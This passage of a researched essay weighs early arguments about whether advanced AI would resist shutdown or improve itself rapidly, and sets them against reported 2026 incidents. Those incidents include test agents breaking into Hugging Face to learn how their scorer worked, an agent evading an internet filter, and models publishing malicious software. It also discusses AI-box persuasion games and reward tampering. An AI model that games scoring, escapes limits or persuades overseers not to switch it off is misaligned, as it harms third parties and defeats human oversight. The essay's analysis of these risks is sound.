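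Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), on a Utrecht University blog, makes a more basic objection, that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside its search space. The program examines legal moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. Pulling out the plug is not a legal move, so it never appears in the search or receives a score. Such a program could play perfectly and still do nothing to keep itself running.

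The objection is right about chess programs, and it gives Hayes the best available defence of his boffin, provided that the boffin searches only among proofs or molecules. It doesn't refute Omohundro, because his robot by definition predicts events in the physical world. The argument then turns to the practical question of how much useful work people can get from systems whose plans don't involve such events.

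Hayes's description blurs this distinction. He said that the boffin has no intentions or desires, but also that the boffin wants to be left alone to think, which is a desire about the world. LessWrong readers picked up on this. One argued that a boffin who can't yet answer a question will do research, and that more computers would help. Marvin Minsky had similarly speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers) might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Another reader defended Hayes, saying that people speak metaphorically when they say software "wants" something. He thought somebody could build a vastly better version of Watson that had no tendency to alter the world.

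These readers were describing different programs. The improved Watson computes the best answer it can with the hardware it has, while Minsky's machine chooses among all possible ways of obtaining an answer, some of which involve taking over other people's hardware. Both programs "just answer questions", so that description is not enough to determine which one someone has built.

### Who is anthropomorphising?

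Some of Omohundro's critics accused him of anthropomorphism, or treating machines as if they were people, and Yudkowsky accused nearly everyone else of the same mistake. An early draft of his 2008 chapter spends several pages on how people think about minds unlike their own (Yudkowsky, 2006). He gives the example of old science fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive, because he treated her attractiveness to him as a fact about her that any creature would notice.

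Yudkowsky also describes a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said they believed God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories in which God saves people from drowning, they described him as being in one place and dealing with one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. This group made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree. Evidently people can sincerely believe that a machine is unlike a person and still imagine it as one.

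He thought the opposite starting point was safer. Humans are all variations on one design, whereas "artificial intelligence" covers every mind that anybody could possibly build, and two such minds might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. This is a reason not to assume that a machine will resent its makers or want to rule, or that it will be modest or easily bored with power. Hayes's boffin is a recognisable human type, and Hayes removed his ambition without noticing how many other human traits remained. A human scientist who wants to be left alone also has ordinary scruples, gets tired, and would be appalled by the idea of demolishing a city to make room for more computers.

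Yudkowsky also warned that the word "intelligence" makes people think of a starving professor with a high IQ, so they imagine an AI that is brilliant at mathematics but bad at persuading people or making long-term plans. Brains also do the work of persuasion and planning, so there is no obvious reason a superintelligence should be bad at them.

Hayes and Yudkowsky both thought that a superintelligent machine would feel nothing towards people. Hayes said that it would have no emotional stance towards them, and Yudkowsky wrote, in the best-known line of his 2008 chapter, that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but you are made of atoms it could use for something else. Hayes found this indifference comforting, while Yudkowsky found it terrifying. Whether indifference is dangerous depends on what the machine is trying to do and how much it can do. Hayes had assumed that it would try to do very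 little and be able to do very little. He said that his question-answerer would have no means of making far-reaching changes even if it wanted to.

### Would a clever machine know better?

Some optimists expected intelligence itself to prevent disaster. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethical behaviour, which would make highly capable systems less of a threat. Dileep George, co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, considered a robot that is asked to dry up a spill and ends up drying up the oceans. He said in the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us* that a robot clever enough to work out how to dry up the oceans would almost certainly be clever enough to understand why that would be a problem.

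The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's 2012 paper. Bostrom claimed that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future suffering except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and he may be right, but the man might still be an excellent planner. Similarly, George's robot could understand that people want to keep the oceans, and use that knowledge to predict where resistance will come from.

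People sometimes object that an intelligent machine would notice that its goal was silly and change it. Yudkowsky had answered this objection with his example of the insect alien. Advanced aliens could perhaps re-engineer themselves to like soft skin, but an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to.

Bostrom presented the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which minds are possible. It implies that a brilliant machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi, and that another could be benevolent, but it doesn't imply anything about which one people are more likely to build. Bostrom thought the pi calculator would probably be easier to build because its goal is so simple. That is plausible when a programmer writes the goal down. But developers train the systems of 2026 largely on human writing, and it is far from clear that this method would produce a machine that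 cares only about pi more easily than one with roughly human motives.

George also had a better argument than the one about the oceans. He said that getting computers to behave with common sense is one of the problems researchers must solve before they have AGI. A robot that can't tell what "dry up that spill" means is a bad product, and its makers will notice long before it could drain the Atlantic. Engineers therefore have a commercial reason to make machines that understand requests. But whether a machine that understands a request will also act on it depends on what its makers have managed to make it pursue.

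Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, generalises Omohundro's drives. Some things are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples were survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He was more careful than Omohundro about the exceptions. An agent might change its own goals in order to make a promise that others can trust. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. An agent with poor technology or equally powerful competitors may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort. The argument for pursuing unlimited resources is clearest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, a situation that people who expected gradual progress thought would never arise.

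In 2016, Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a summary of both theses and asked which parts he denied. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found too much jargon in the rest of the first thesis to be sure whether he agreed with it.

### A street lamp with a budget

In the discussion under Hayes's interview, one reader, who said he thought like an engineer, wanted AIs to have narrow and limited goals. Another objected that a narrow goal can still have wide effects, since a machine that tries to keep a street corner at a constant brightness might dislike the sun for rising and setting. The engineer replied that no competent person would ask for constant brightness, and that he would specify a broad band. A third reader argued that this would not help, because the humans might decommission the lamp and were wasting energy it would need for future lighting,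 so within a week there would be no more humans.

The engineer was annoyed by the assumption that he would be so careless, and he sketched a better lamp. It earns points for light within the acceptable band, but only for five years, after which its owners review the system. It also loses points for every resource it uses, and the penalty rises steeply as it uses more.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lamp earns 1 point for each hour of correct light, so a perfect five-year record earns 43,800 points. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of somebody removing it early, and that it would then lose half of those points on average, or 21,900. The expected loss is 0.02 × 21,900 = 438 points, so the lamp gains by preventing its removal only if doing so uses up fewer than 438 points. It would send the council a message if that used up 1 point, but it would not build a guard robot if that used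 up 10,000.

The result depends on the design, as these variations show. The numbers are again purely illustrative.

| Lamp | Most it would pay to prevent removal |
|---|---|
| Five years, 2% risk | 438 points |
| Five years, 2% risk, but resistance works only half the time | 219 points |
| Five years, 20% risk | 4,380 points |
| 1,000 years, 2% risk, removal halfway through on average | 87,600 points |

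Omohundro is right that the lamp has some reason to protect itself, because 438 is more than zero. But the reason can be weak, as the engineer says, and a weak reason won't lead the lamp to conquer the Earth if doing so takes a lot of resources. Another reader gave the example of his own wish to eat something tasty every day. Becoming dictator of the world would improve his chances, but there are much easier ways to get tasty food. Bostrom's paper is consistent with this. He imagined an agent that wants only 32 paperclips and, after making them, uses ever more resources to check the count. He specified that this happens if the extra checking has no relevant downside for the agent.

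Much of the difficulty lies in the example's assumptions. The lamp weighs only the drawbacks that somebody has thought to list for it. If an easy way of preventing its removal would injure an electrician, and injuries aren't on the list, the lamp considers it worthwhile. The effort an action takes also depends on ability, so seizing control of the local power grid is hopelessly difficult for a street lamp but might be easy for a superintelligence.

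A sceptical reader also pointed out that the lamp might build a second machine that pursues the same goal without any budget, and hide that machine's activities from itself. The engineer answered that the budget should cover all resources directed towards the goal, no matter who or what uses them. He admitted that defining this in terms a machine could use was a hard problem, though he thought anyone able to build a machine capable of such schemes would already have solved it. The example also assumes that the owners can write down the lamp's goal and be sure the lamp actually has that goal.

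### Tools and agents

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique called *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. One of his main complaints was that the Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can. It scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then follow the route, ignore it or change the settings, and Google Maps has no motive to trick them into taking its advice.

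Karnofsky thought that AGI could work in the same way. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best by some measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the main alternatives. Since most software already works like a tool, he expected that people could develop very powerful tools first, and perhaps use them to work out whether agents would be safe. This is a much more careful version of Hayes's argument about the boffin. Karnofsky needed to claim only that a person decides whether to act on the machine's calculation, not that the machine has no goals.

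Yudkowsky answered the following month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that Google Maps is safe largely because its users understand what a good route is and can easily check one. A superintelligence's plan to cure a disease, for example, might have millions of consequences, too many for any user to read. The machine would have to choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it would have to know what people care about, and that is a large part of the problem of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky accepted tools as one option among several, but said it would take specialists to tell whether a particular design was safe.

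An answer can also change the world by changing what its reader does. A LessWrong reader discussing Hayes's interview imagined asking a machine who was likely to commit a crime tomorrow. If it names the right person, the police may prevent the crime, which would make the prediction wrong. A machine that scores its answers by whether they come true would do better with an answer that leads the police to let the crime happen. It would manipulate people without hostility and without leaving its box. But a machine would do this only if it considered the effects of its answers when choosing them. One that estimates what would happen if it said nothing would have no such incentive, so designers could still aim to maintain Karnofsky's distinction.

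A more practical problem with tools is that their restrictions can make them less useful. Laurent Orseau, who worked on the theory of AGI, told Kruel that the safest AI he could think of was a question-answering system that isn't allowed to ask its own questions. But he said it might not become as clever as people would like, because it couldn't learn independently. When Ozkural argued that nobody needs autonomous machines, a reader replied that keeping a human in the loop all the time is too slow.

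That reader turned out to be right about the market. By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling their systems as agents that write and run programs, use websites and work on a task for hours. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Ozkural and Karnofsky had argued that people could have powerful AI without agents. That may well be true, but the AI companies had strong commercial reasons to build them.

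### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test was meant to measure skill at computer security, and Hugging Face was not part of it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

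METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated the agents' reasons and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* OpenAI had supposedly isolated the roughly 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, more than to steal the answers.

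This is strong evidence against the third premise of the reassuring argument. Nobody had to tell the agents to attack the company, and METR's explanation involves neither hatred of humans nor a desire for power. The agents had a task with a score, and information about the scorer would plausibly help. Omohundro raised a similar worry in 2008, when he pointed out that if a chess robot's goal is to increase the number in its internal register of games won, it has a reason to tamper with the register instead of playing chess.

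The second premise holds up better if read literally. Hayes said nobody would set out to build an ambitious machine, and OpenAI did not. But it did build systems that pursue goals over many steps, and the attack suggests that this can be enough to make a machine dangerous. The attack does little to weaken the first premise, since METR's explanation doesn't require machines to have developed human passions.

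The incident is less informative about the grander predictions. Wanting to know how a test is marked falls far short of acquiring unlimited resources, and METR's conclusion about motive does not show that the agents cared about their own survival. They also may not have worked out a plan in the way Omohundro described. Training that rewards high scores could instead leave a system with a habit of investigating whatever produces the scores, which would look much the same from outside. About 500 of the agents did not join in. Bostrom's cautious claim that many agents will pursue such goals fits this better than Omohundro's claim that almost all will.

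A machine that only calculates, the kind Ozkural argued for, could not have carried out the attack, so his case for it is stronger now than it was in 2011. Brooks's requirements for a dangerous AI now look less plausible. He thought it would need an intention to be evil, as well as dexterous hands or other tools superior to ours. The agents broke into Hugging Face over a computer network, and as far as METR could tell, they did it to find out how their test was marked.

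## Could a machine outgrow its makers and resist being switched off?

Most of the researchers who reassured Kruel assumed that a machine's owners could switch it off, which would make a badly chosen goal much less frightening. They also doubted that a machine would improve itself fast enough to escape human control. The two beliefs are connected, because a machine slightly cleverer than last year's is far easier to control than one that goes from mediocre to superhuman over a weekend.

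The most detailed replies of the period come from a debate in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on a blog they shared. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts, along with the transcript of a live rematch in 2011. ("Foom" is their word for a hard takeoff.)

### Does learning make a program more intelligent?

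Hayes put the chance of a machine rapidly improving itself to superhuman levels at zero. He told Kruel that a learning program is the same thing after learning as before. He thought that people who learn become "more informed, but not more intelligent", and that the same was true of machines. For example, a spam filter trained on a million messages still sorts mail by the procedure its programmers gave it.

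Yudkowsky accepted part of this argument. He thought human brains had stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand years, while farming, science and the division of labour made people vastly more capable. All of that was learning in Hayes's sense. Yudkowsky expected AI to be different because a program could also rewrite the part of itself that does the learning, which people cannot do to their own brains.

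Hayes objected that nobody had ever demonstrated self-modification "in any useful sense". The few examples, which Yudkowsky himself discussed, are not very impressive. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can work on its own code, but it gets only a single boost of perhaps 50%. EURISKO, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, including rules for improving rules. The new ones worked noticeably better and led to a few more changes, but then the improvement stopped. Yudkowsky's explanation was that both programs were far weaker than the humans who wrote them, so they could not improve themselves very much. That may be right, but the examples available in 2011 supported Hayes's objection.

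Hayes's argument has a gap, because a program that never changes itself can still write a better program, just as a human researcher with an unchanging brain can. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and his point about learning does not rule out a long series of such improvements.

Another researcher, whom Kruel quoted anonymously, pointed out that many human-level minds have worked on AI for a long time and "haven't added up to even a single human", and asked why a human-level AI should be more successful at making itself smarter.

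This was a fair description of the field in 2011, but Kruel was asking what happens after somebody succeeds. By then, researchers have together built a machine with human-level intelligence, and the relevant question is how much work the next improvement takes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 researchers took fifty years to reach human level, which is 500,000 years of work, and that an equally large improvement takes the same amount again. One machine thinking at human speed would need 500,000 years. But people can copy software, and 100,000 copies that each think ten times as fast as a person would need six months, provided that the work divides neatly among them and there are enough computers to run them.

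Yudkowsky thought the difference in speed might be much greater than that. A neuron fires at best about a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, a ratio of 20 million. He admitted that nobody knew how to use those cycles for thinking.

Kevin Korb, a machine-learning lecturer at Monash, gave what is probably the best answer to the unnamed researcher. He thought rapid self-improvement depended on how people got to AGI. He expected it if they got there through breakthroughs in design, but put its probability at about zero if they merely recorded a human brain in minute detail and ran the recording, presumably because the machine would understand its own workings no better than they did. The systems of 2026 fall in between. Engineers understand the training method, but training produces billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer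 reads code. A model that inspects itself faces the same difficulty, which is one reason to doubt Yudkowsky's picture of an AI rewriting its own source code.

### Limits and diminishing returns

Laurent Orseau, the AGI theorist who suggested a question-answering system as the safest design, expected self-improvement to be slow. He guessed that if somebody copied a whole human brain into a computer, it would take us a long time to make it vastly better. He reasoned that natural selection would probably have produced any easy improvement to the software already, and that the hardware would improve only as fast as computer chips do.

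Orseau also mentioned NP-hardness. Many useful problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, are NP-hard, and nobody knows an exact method for solving them that is fast on every large case. With the known exact methods, the work grows roughly exponentially as the problem gets bigger. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because doubling ten times multiplies the work by 1,024.

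Ozkural generalised this into an argument about intelligence. If a machine looks for solutions by searching through all possible programs, from shortest to longest, each extra binary digit doubles the number of candidates. Doubling the computer's speed therefore lets it search programs only one digit longer in the same time. If the length of the solutions it can find is a good measure of intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly as computing power grows exponentially. Ozkural told Kruel to treat this argument with some scepticism.

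Yudkowsky replied that the arithmetic applies to stupid methods. Deep Blue searched the raw tree of possible chess moves, and such a program needs exponentially more time for each equal step up the rankings. Human players seem to climb at a roughly constant rate per hour of study, because they learn the regularities of the game. Similarly, a delivery company needs only a good route, not the shortest one, and clever methods find good routes quickly.

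He also thought human evolution was evidence against severe diminishing returns. A human brain is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Getting from something like a chimpanzee to Einstein did not take a brain a hundred times as powerful. Orseau was probably wrong to assume that natural selection would have found every easy improvement, since it can only make small changes to what already exists and was limited to slow neurons. Still, human evolution is only one case, and Yudkowsky himself warned that such biological analogies are always fraught. Humans may have little more raw mental power than chimpanzees and use it in a few more areas.

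Monica Anderson argued that intelligence is for prediction, and that the everyday world is too complex for anyone to predict well. She was asked, in effect, when an AI would be substantially better than humans, which to her meant significantly outpredicting them in ordinary life, and she answered never. She thought more AIs would make prediction harder, because each is one more complicated thing for the others to predict.

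She gave no numbers, but she may have had in mind something like weather forecasting. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times as precisely makes the forecast useful for only ten more days. Ordinary life probably contains many problems like this. But humans and chimpanzees live in the same unpredictable world, and humans have done far better in it. Intelligence also helps people depend less on prediction. A farmer who can't forecast next month's rain can dig an irrigation ditch. Yudkowsky found it suspiciously convenient that stories about diminishing returns so often have them begin at or just before the human level.

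These arguments differ in how much they deny.

| Who | Could AI become far more capable than people? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes | Already superhuman in some ways, but self-improvement won't take it there | Zero chance within five years of human level |
| Anderson | Not at predicting everyday life | 0.00% within five years |
| Unnamed researcher | Not ruled out | Human-level AI would not lead immediately to more |
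| Orseau | Unsure that "vastly superhuman" is possible | Relatively slow, with no sudden explosion expected |
| John Tromp | Yes | Perhaps a decade or two after human level |
| Ozkural | Yes, possibly hundreds of thousands of times smarter than a person | 10% chance of a thousandfold gain within five years |

Only Hayes and Anderson came close to saying that people will never face a machine that has outgrown them. The others said that people would have years to prepare. Those years would be valuable, but only if someone used them. Orseau added that we may need to prepare for a faster change "just in case".

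### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson is the best-known defender of gradual growth from this period, although what he called gradual would alarm most people. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* gives his account of history as a series of eras, each growing between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Econlib (2008) quotes his conclusion that if the next change resembles the last two, the world economy, which now doubles every 15 years or so, would soon double every week to month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months.)

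Hanson did expect a kind of explosion, but he thought the whole economy would go through it together, with many firms and machines trading and copying each other's ideas. He later estimated from the earlier transitions that the change would take roughly a decade. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that this seems like plenty of time for ordinary testing of big computer systems to reveal problems.

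He doubted that one small project would leave everyone else behind. He described this possibility, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, as a single AI team becoming better at theft or innovation than the rest of the world put together. During the 2008 debate he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving its own tools and plans to keep the results secret until it can suddenly take over most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

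Hanson thought that the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had already come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could show an audience in San Francisco hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse most of them had seen. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone, yet his team did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine, which led to the railway.

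Hanson summed up his case in *Foom Debate, Again*. Over a few million years, he argued, many dozens of factors that affect growth have come and gone, but overall growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor. If "many dozens" means about sixty, this record suggests a 5% chance that a new factor would cause such a jump. Hanson thought that all three jumps came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and he noted that the gains from each were more evenly spread than those from the one before.

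Yudkowsky called this sort of argument "reference class tennis". Hanson compares AI to farming and industry, somebody else compares it to the first human brains, and neither gives up his comparison. Yudkowsky preferred to argue from what would be new about AI, which he illustrated with a bond. If you spend the interest, the total you have received grows in a straight line (y = mt). If you use the interest to buy more bonds, your money grows exponentially (dy/dt = my, with solution y = e^(mt)). He argued that human brains have so far improved technology without technology improving the brains, whereas an AI that designs better AI would be improving the intelligence that does the designing.

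This doesn't guarantee an explosion, as the compiler shows. Yudkowsky thought that a process feeding on itself like this would either fizzle out or explode, and that steady growth would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. Suppose a first round of 100 improvements makes a second round possible, and so on. If each round is 90% as large as the last, the total never exceeds 1,000. If each is 110% as large, round 51 alone adds more than 11,000. The pace stays roughly steady only if the ratio is very close to 100%.

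One reader replied that this is convincing only if nothing in the process pushes back against growth. Yudkowsky answered that the human economy is slowed by bureaucracies that expand whenever times are good, but that human stupidity and conflicting incentives would not hold back an AI. He seems to dismiss the objection too quickly. The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that companies like Intel were already self-improving superintelligences. Intel used its fastest chips to design faster ones, and it grew, but not explosively. Naam noted that Google's growth was also slowing in percentage terms. Vinding quotes him in *When Machines Improve Machines* and adds that even a million times as many programmers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy, which are limits an AI couldn't remove by being more sensible than a bureaucracy.

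Yudkowsky's answer about hardware was that an AI might steal it. He imagined a program on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to make the improvements it had planned. It then takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. He suggested that 10,000 times as much computing might make such an AI only ten times as fast at improving itself, which would cut the fifty years to five. That is a large gain, and later improvements would come faster still, but five years is much longer than a weekend. His argument needed several such advantages to compound, and he said himself that nobody could calculate how quickly they would.

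They also disagreed about what an AI could do with its intelligence. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence could order custom-made proteins by post and use them to build its own molecular factories. Hanson found it hard to believe that a week-old machine that had had no other visible effect on the world would know enough to create an industry more powerful than everybody else's. This seems a stronger objection than his list of three historical jumps, because learning about the world takes experiments, and many experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is.

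Not all of Hanson's forecasts have aged well. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. But he also said there that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one, and that claim doesn't depend on when human-level AI arrives.

### How much AI research does AI do?

An early version of the loop was visible by 2026. Anthropic reported in September that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure should be read with some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and humans still supervised the work. Even so, the increase is very large, and it contradicts any reading of Hayes in which AI would not help improve AI.

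Anthropic did not, however, find a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Both sides could cite this as support, but simple arithmetic suggests that neither should make too much of it. Suppose that Claude's 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time and now takes none. The other 74% still takes as long as before, so the whole job goes about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work. At 90% the job would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The real gains would be smaller because AI work takes time and computers, and research doesn't divide into neat shares. Still, the arithmetic shows how an explosion could look unremarkable until quite late, and why the last few tasks that need a human, or an experiment that nobody can hurry, could prevent one.

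A July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues gives some evidence about what those last tasks are. It tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research by giving them research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers reviewed both sets of results and rejected them. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that writing the code was the easier part and that people were still needed to judge which results were worth having.

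So far, this looks more like what Orseau and Hanson expected than the rapid change over a weekend that Yudkowsky feared. It does not fully support Hanson's view, because he argued that AI would need many small improvements from across the economy, and the improvement loop now runs inside a few companies.

### Pitchforks and plugs

Anderson was sure that, if growth is gradual, people could switch off a machine that misbehaved. She argued that any intelligence must be fallible in such a complex world, and that people can sooner or later unplug a fallible machine, even one "designed to be unstoppable". In her view, ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always deal with the latest model.

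Anderson's argument about control is better than it sounds, because people would have clever machines of their own. It works well if this year's model is only slightly better than last year's. But if the new model has just gone through a hard takeoff, the ten old copies may be no more use than ten chimpanzees. Yudkowsky made this point about brains in 2008, when he observed that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human. Anderson could therefore use the argument only because she had already rejected rapid growth.

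She also assumed that the old machines would side with the humans. Nothing guarantees this, and in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face hundreds of copies helped one another. The people with pitchforks would also need to know which computer to attack. Orseau doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but he still worried that an AGI could gain far more power than humanity without being much more intelligent. He thought it would be very hard to put in jail, and that it could restore itself from backups, send emails in other people's names and break into secure sites by tricking the staff.

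Another weak point is the person who controls the off switch, whom the machine might persuade not to use it. Yudkowsky had run a role-playing game in which one player pretends to be an AI confined to a box and tries to talk the other into releasing it. He won his first two games as the AI. A LessWrong reader told Kruel that another player, Justin Corwin, had won 24 out of 26. The players were volunteers with little at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how a trained guard would behave, but they make it harder to believe that nobody would ever be persuaded.

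People may also become unwilling to switch off a machine because they need it. Tromp saw little risk as long as computers only assist the humans in control, and more as they take over industry, medicine and infrastructure. Peter Gacs, who works on the theory of computation, thought this was already happening day by day, because handing decisions to machines gives people an advantage over their competitors. He illustrated this with a story he had made up almost forty years earlier, in which the Third World War breaks out and each superpower asks its computer what to do. The Soviet computer advises dropping the first bomb on the Kremlin, and the American one advises bombing the Pentagon. The Americans have enough common sense left to refuse. The Soviets obey and win, because both computers were right. The machines rule from then on, although people are still able to switch them off.

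David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, expected people to be so worried about the misuse of intelligent computers that they would adopt safeguards. Yet he also told Kruel that awareness of the risks was probably too low, and that he had been surprised people were not more concerned. He thought designers should build some kind of ethics into robots, but would have to understand them well enough to be sure the robots couldn't get around it. His forecast may well be right, but it can't be a reason to relax, because the safeguards he expected depend on people being worried.

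Peter Bentley didn't think safeguards were necessary. "There is no danger from clever AI", he wrote, only from AI so stupid that it kills us by accident. He argued that humans are the ultimate killers, having wiped out many other species, and that a computer would have to be very stupid to get in their way. He thought a computer with any intelligence at all would be friendly.

On this argument, clever machines will behave because they are afraid of us, or at least because they can work out what we would do to them. That could be true while people are stronger, but it gives a machine no reason to behave once they aren't, and a machine clever enough to be deterred could wait until then. Orseau also told a story about this, in which you are walking in the woods, hours from your car, and a filthy, insulting stranger will not leave you alone. You have a box in your pocket with a button that would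 make him vanish painlessly, with no witnesses and no legal trouble. Orseau suspected that most people would be highly tempted to press it, and much less tempted if they had to use a gun. He suggested that how moral we are may depend on how much power we have.

He didn't think the situation was hopeless, because an AGI would also want to avoid serious risks, and people could treat it as an ally if it turned hostile only when its own life was at stake. This is quite sensible advice for dealing with a machine roughly as strong as its makers.

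### When the companies pressed stop

In the summer of 2026, AI companies had to stop some of their systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that, following the Hugging Face attack, it had paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. A month later, it said it had halted external tests of this kind and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

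OpenAI had to halt some of its work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, on the 20th an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

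Anderson and Plaisted's arguments hold up rather well. The machines were fallible, and people did unplug them, at considerable cost to the companies. Competition did not make stopping impossible, at least for a few weeks.

But in each case the companies acted after something had gone wrong, and they were sometimes slow to notice. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July dated back to April. One of its models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, and switching off the model would not have removed the package from any of them. A week's delay matters little when the machine is only slightly better than the last one, but it would decide the outcome in Yudkowsky's scenario.

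The companies also decided for themselves when to pause and resume work. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that under its new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still paused some of its work that summer.

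## Why did some builders of AGI accept the risk but reject the alarm?

Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Richard Loosemore were all trying to build AGI, so they could not take comfort in the idea that it was far off. Goertzel thought AGI was likely this century, and Wang agreed, though for him it depended on what one meant by AGI. Loosemore told Kruel there was a 90% chance of AI as good as humans at science and engineering by 2025. All three accepted that safety mattered, but they thought the Singularity Institute had misjudged the danger and was recommending the wrong work.

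### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about his own AGI project, and several readers told him they hoped it would fail. One said that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel answered that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was his name for the claim that people who work towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design are highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. (He wrote "involuntary" because he hoped people would one day be free to turn themselves into something more than human.)

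Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, and he complained that he could not find a clear argument for the claim anywhere. He therefore put one together from what people around the Institute had told him:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into having little respect for them.
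3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

He granted that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts all this. He found the claim about random minds plausible but was not convinced. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages a mind from squashing others, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. He doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He said the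 odds of different outcomes after a takeoff depended on features of the machine that people could discover only by experimenting with early versions.

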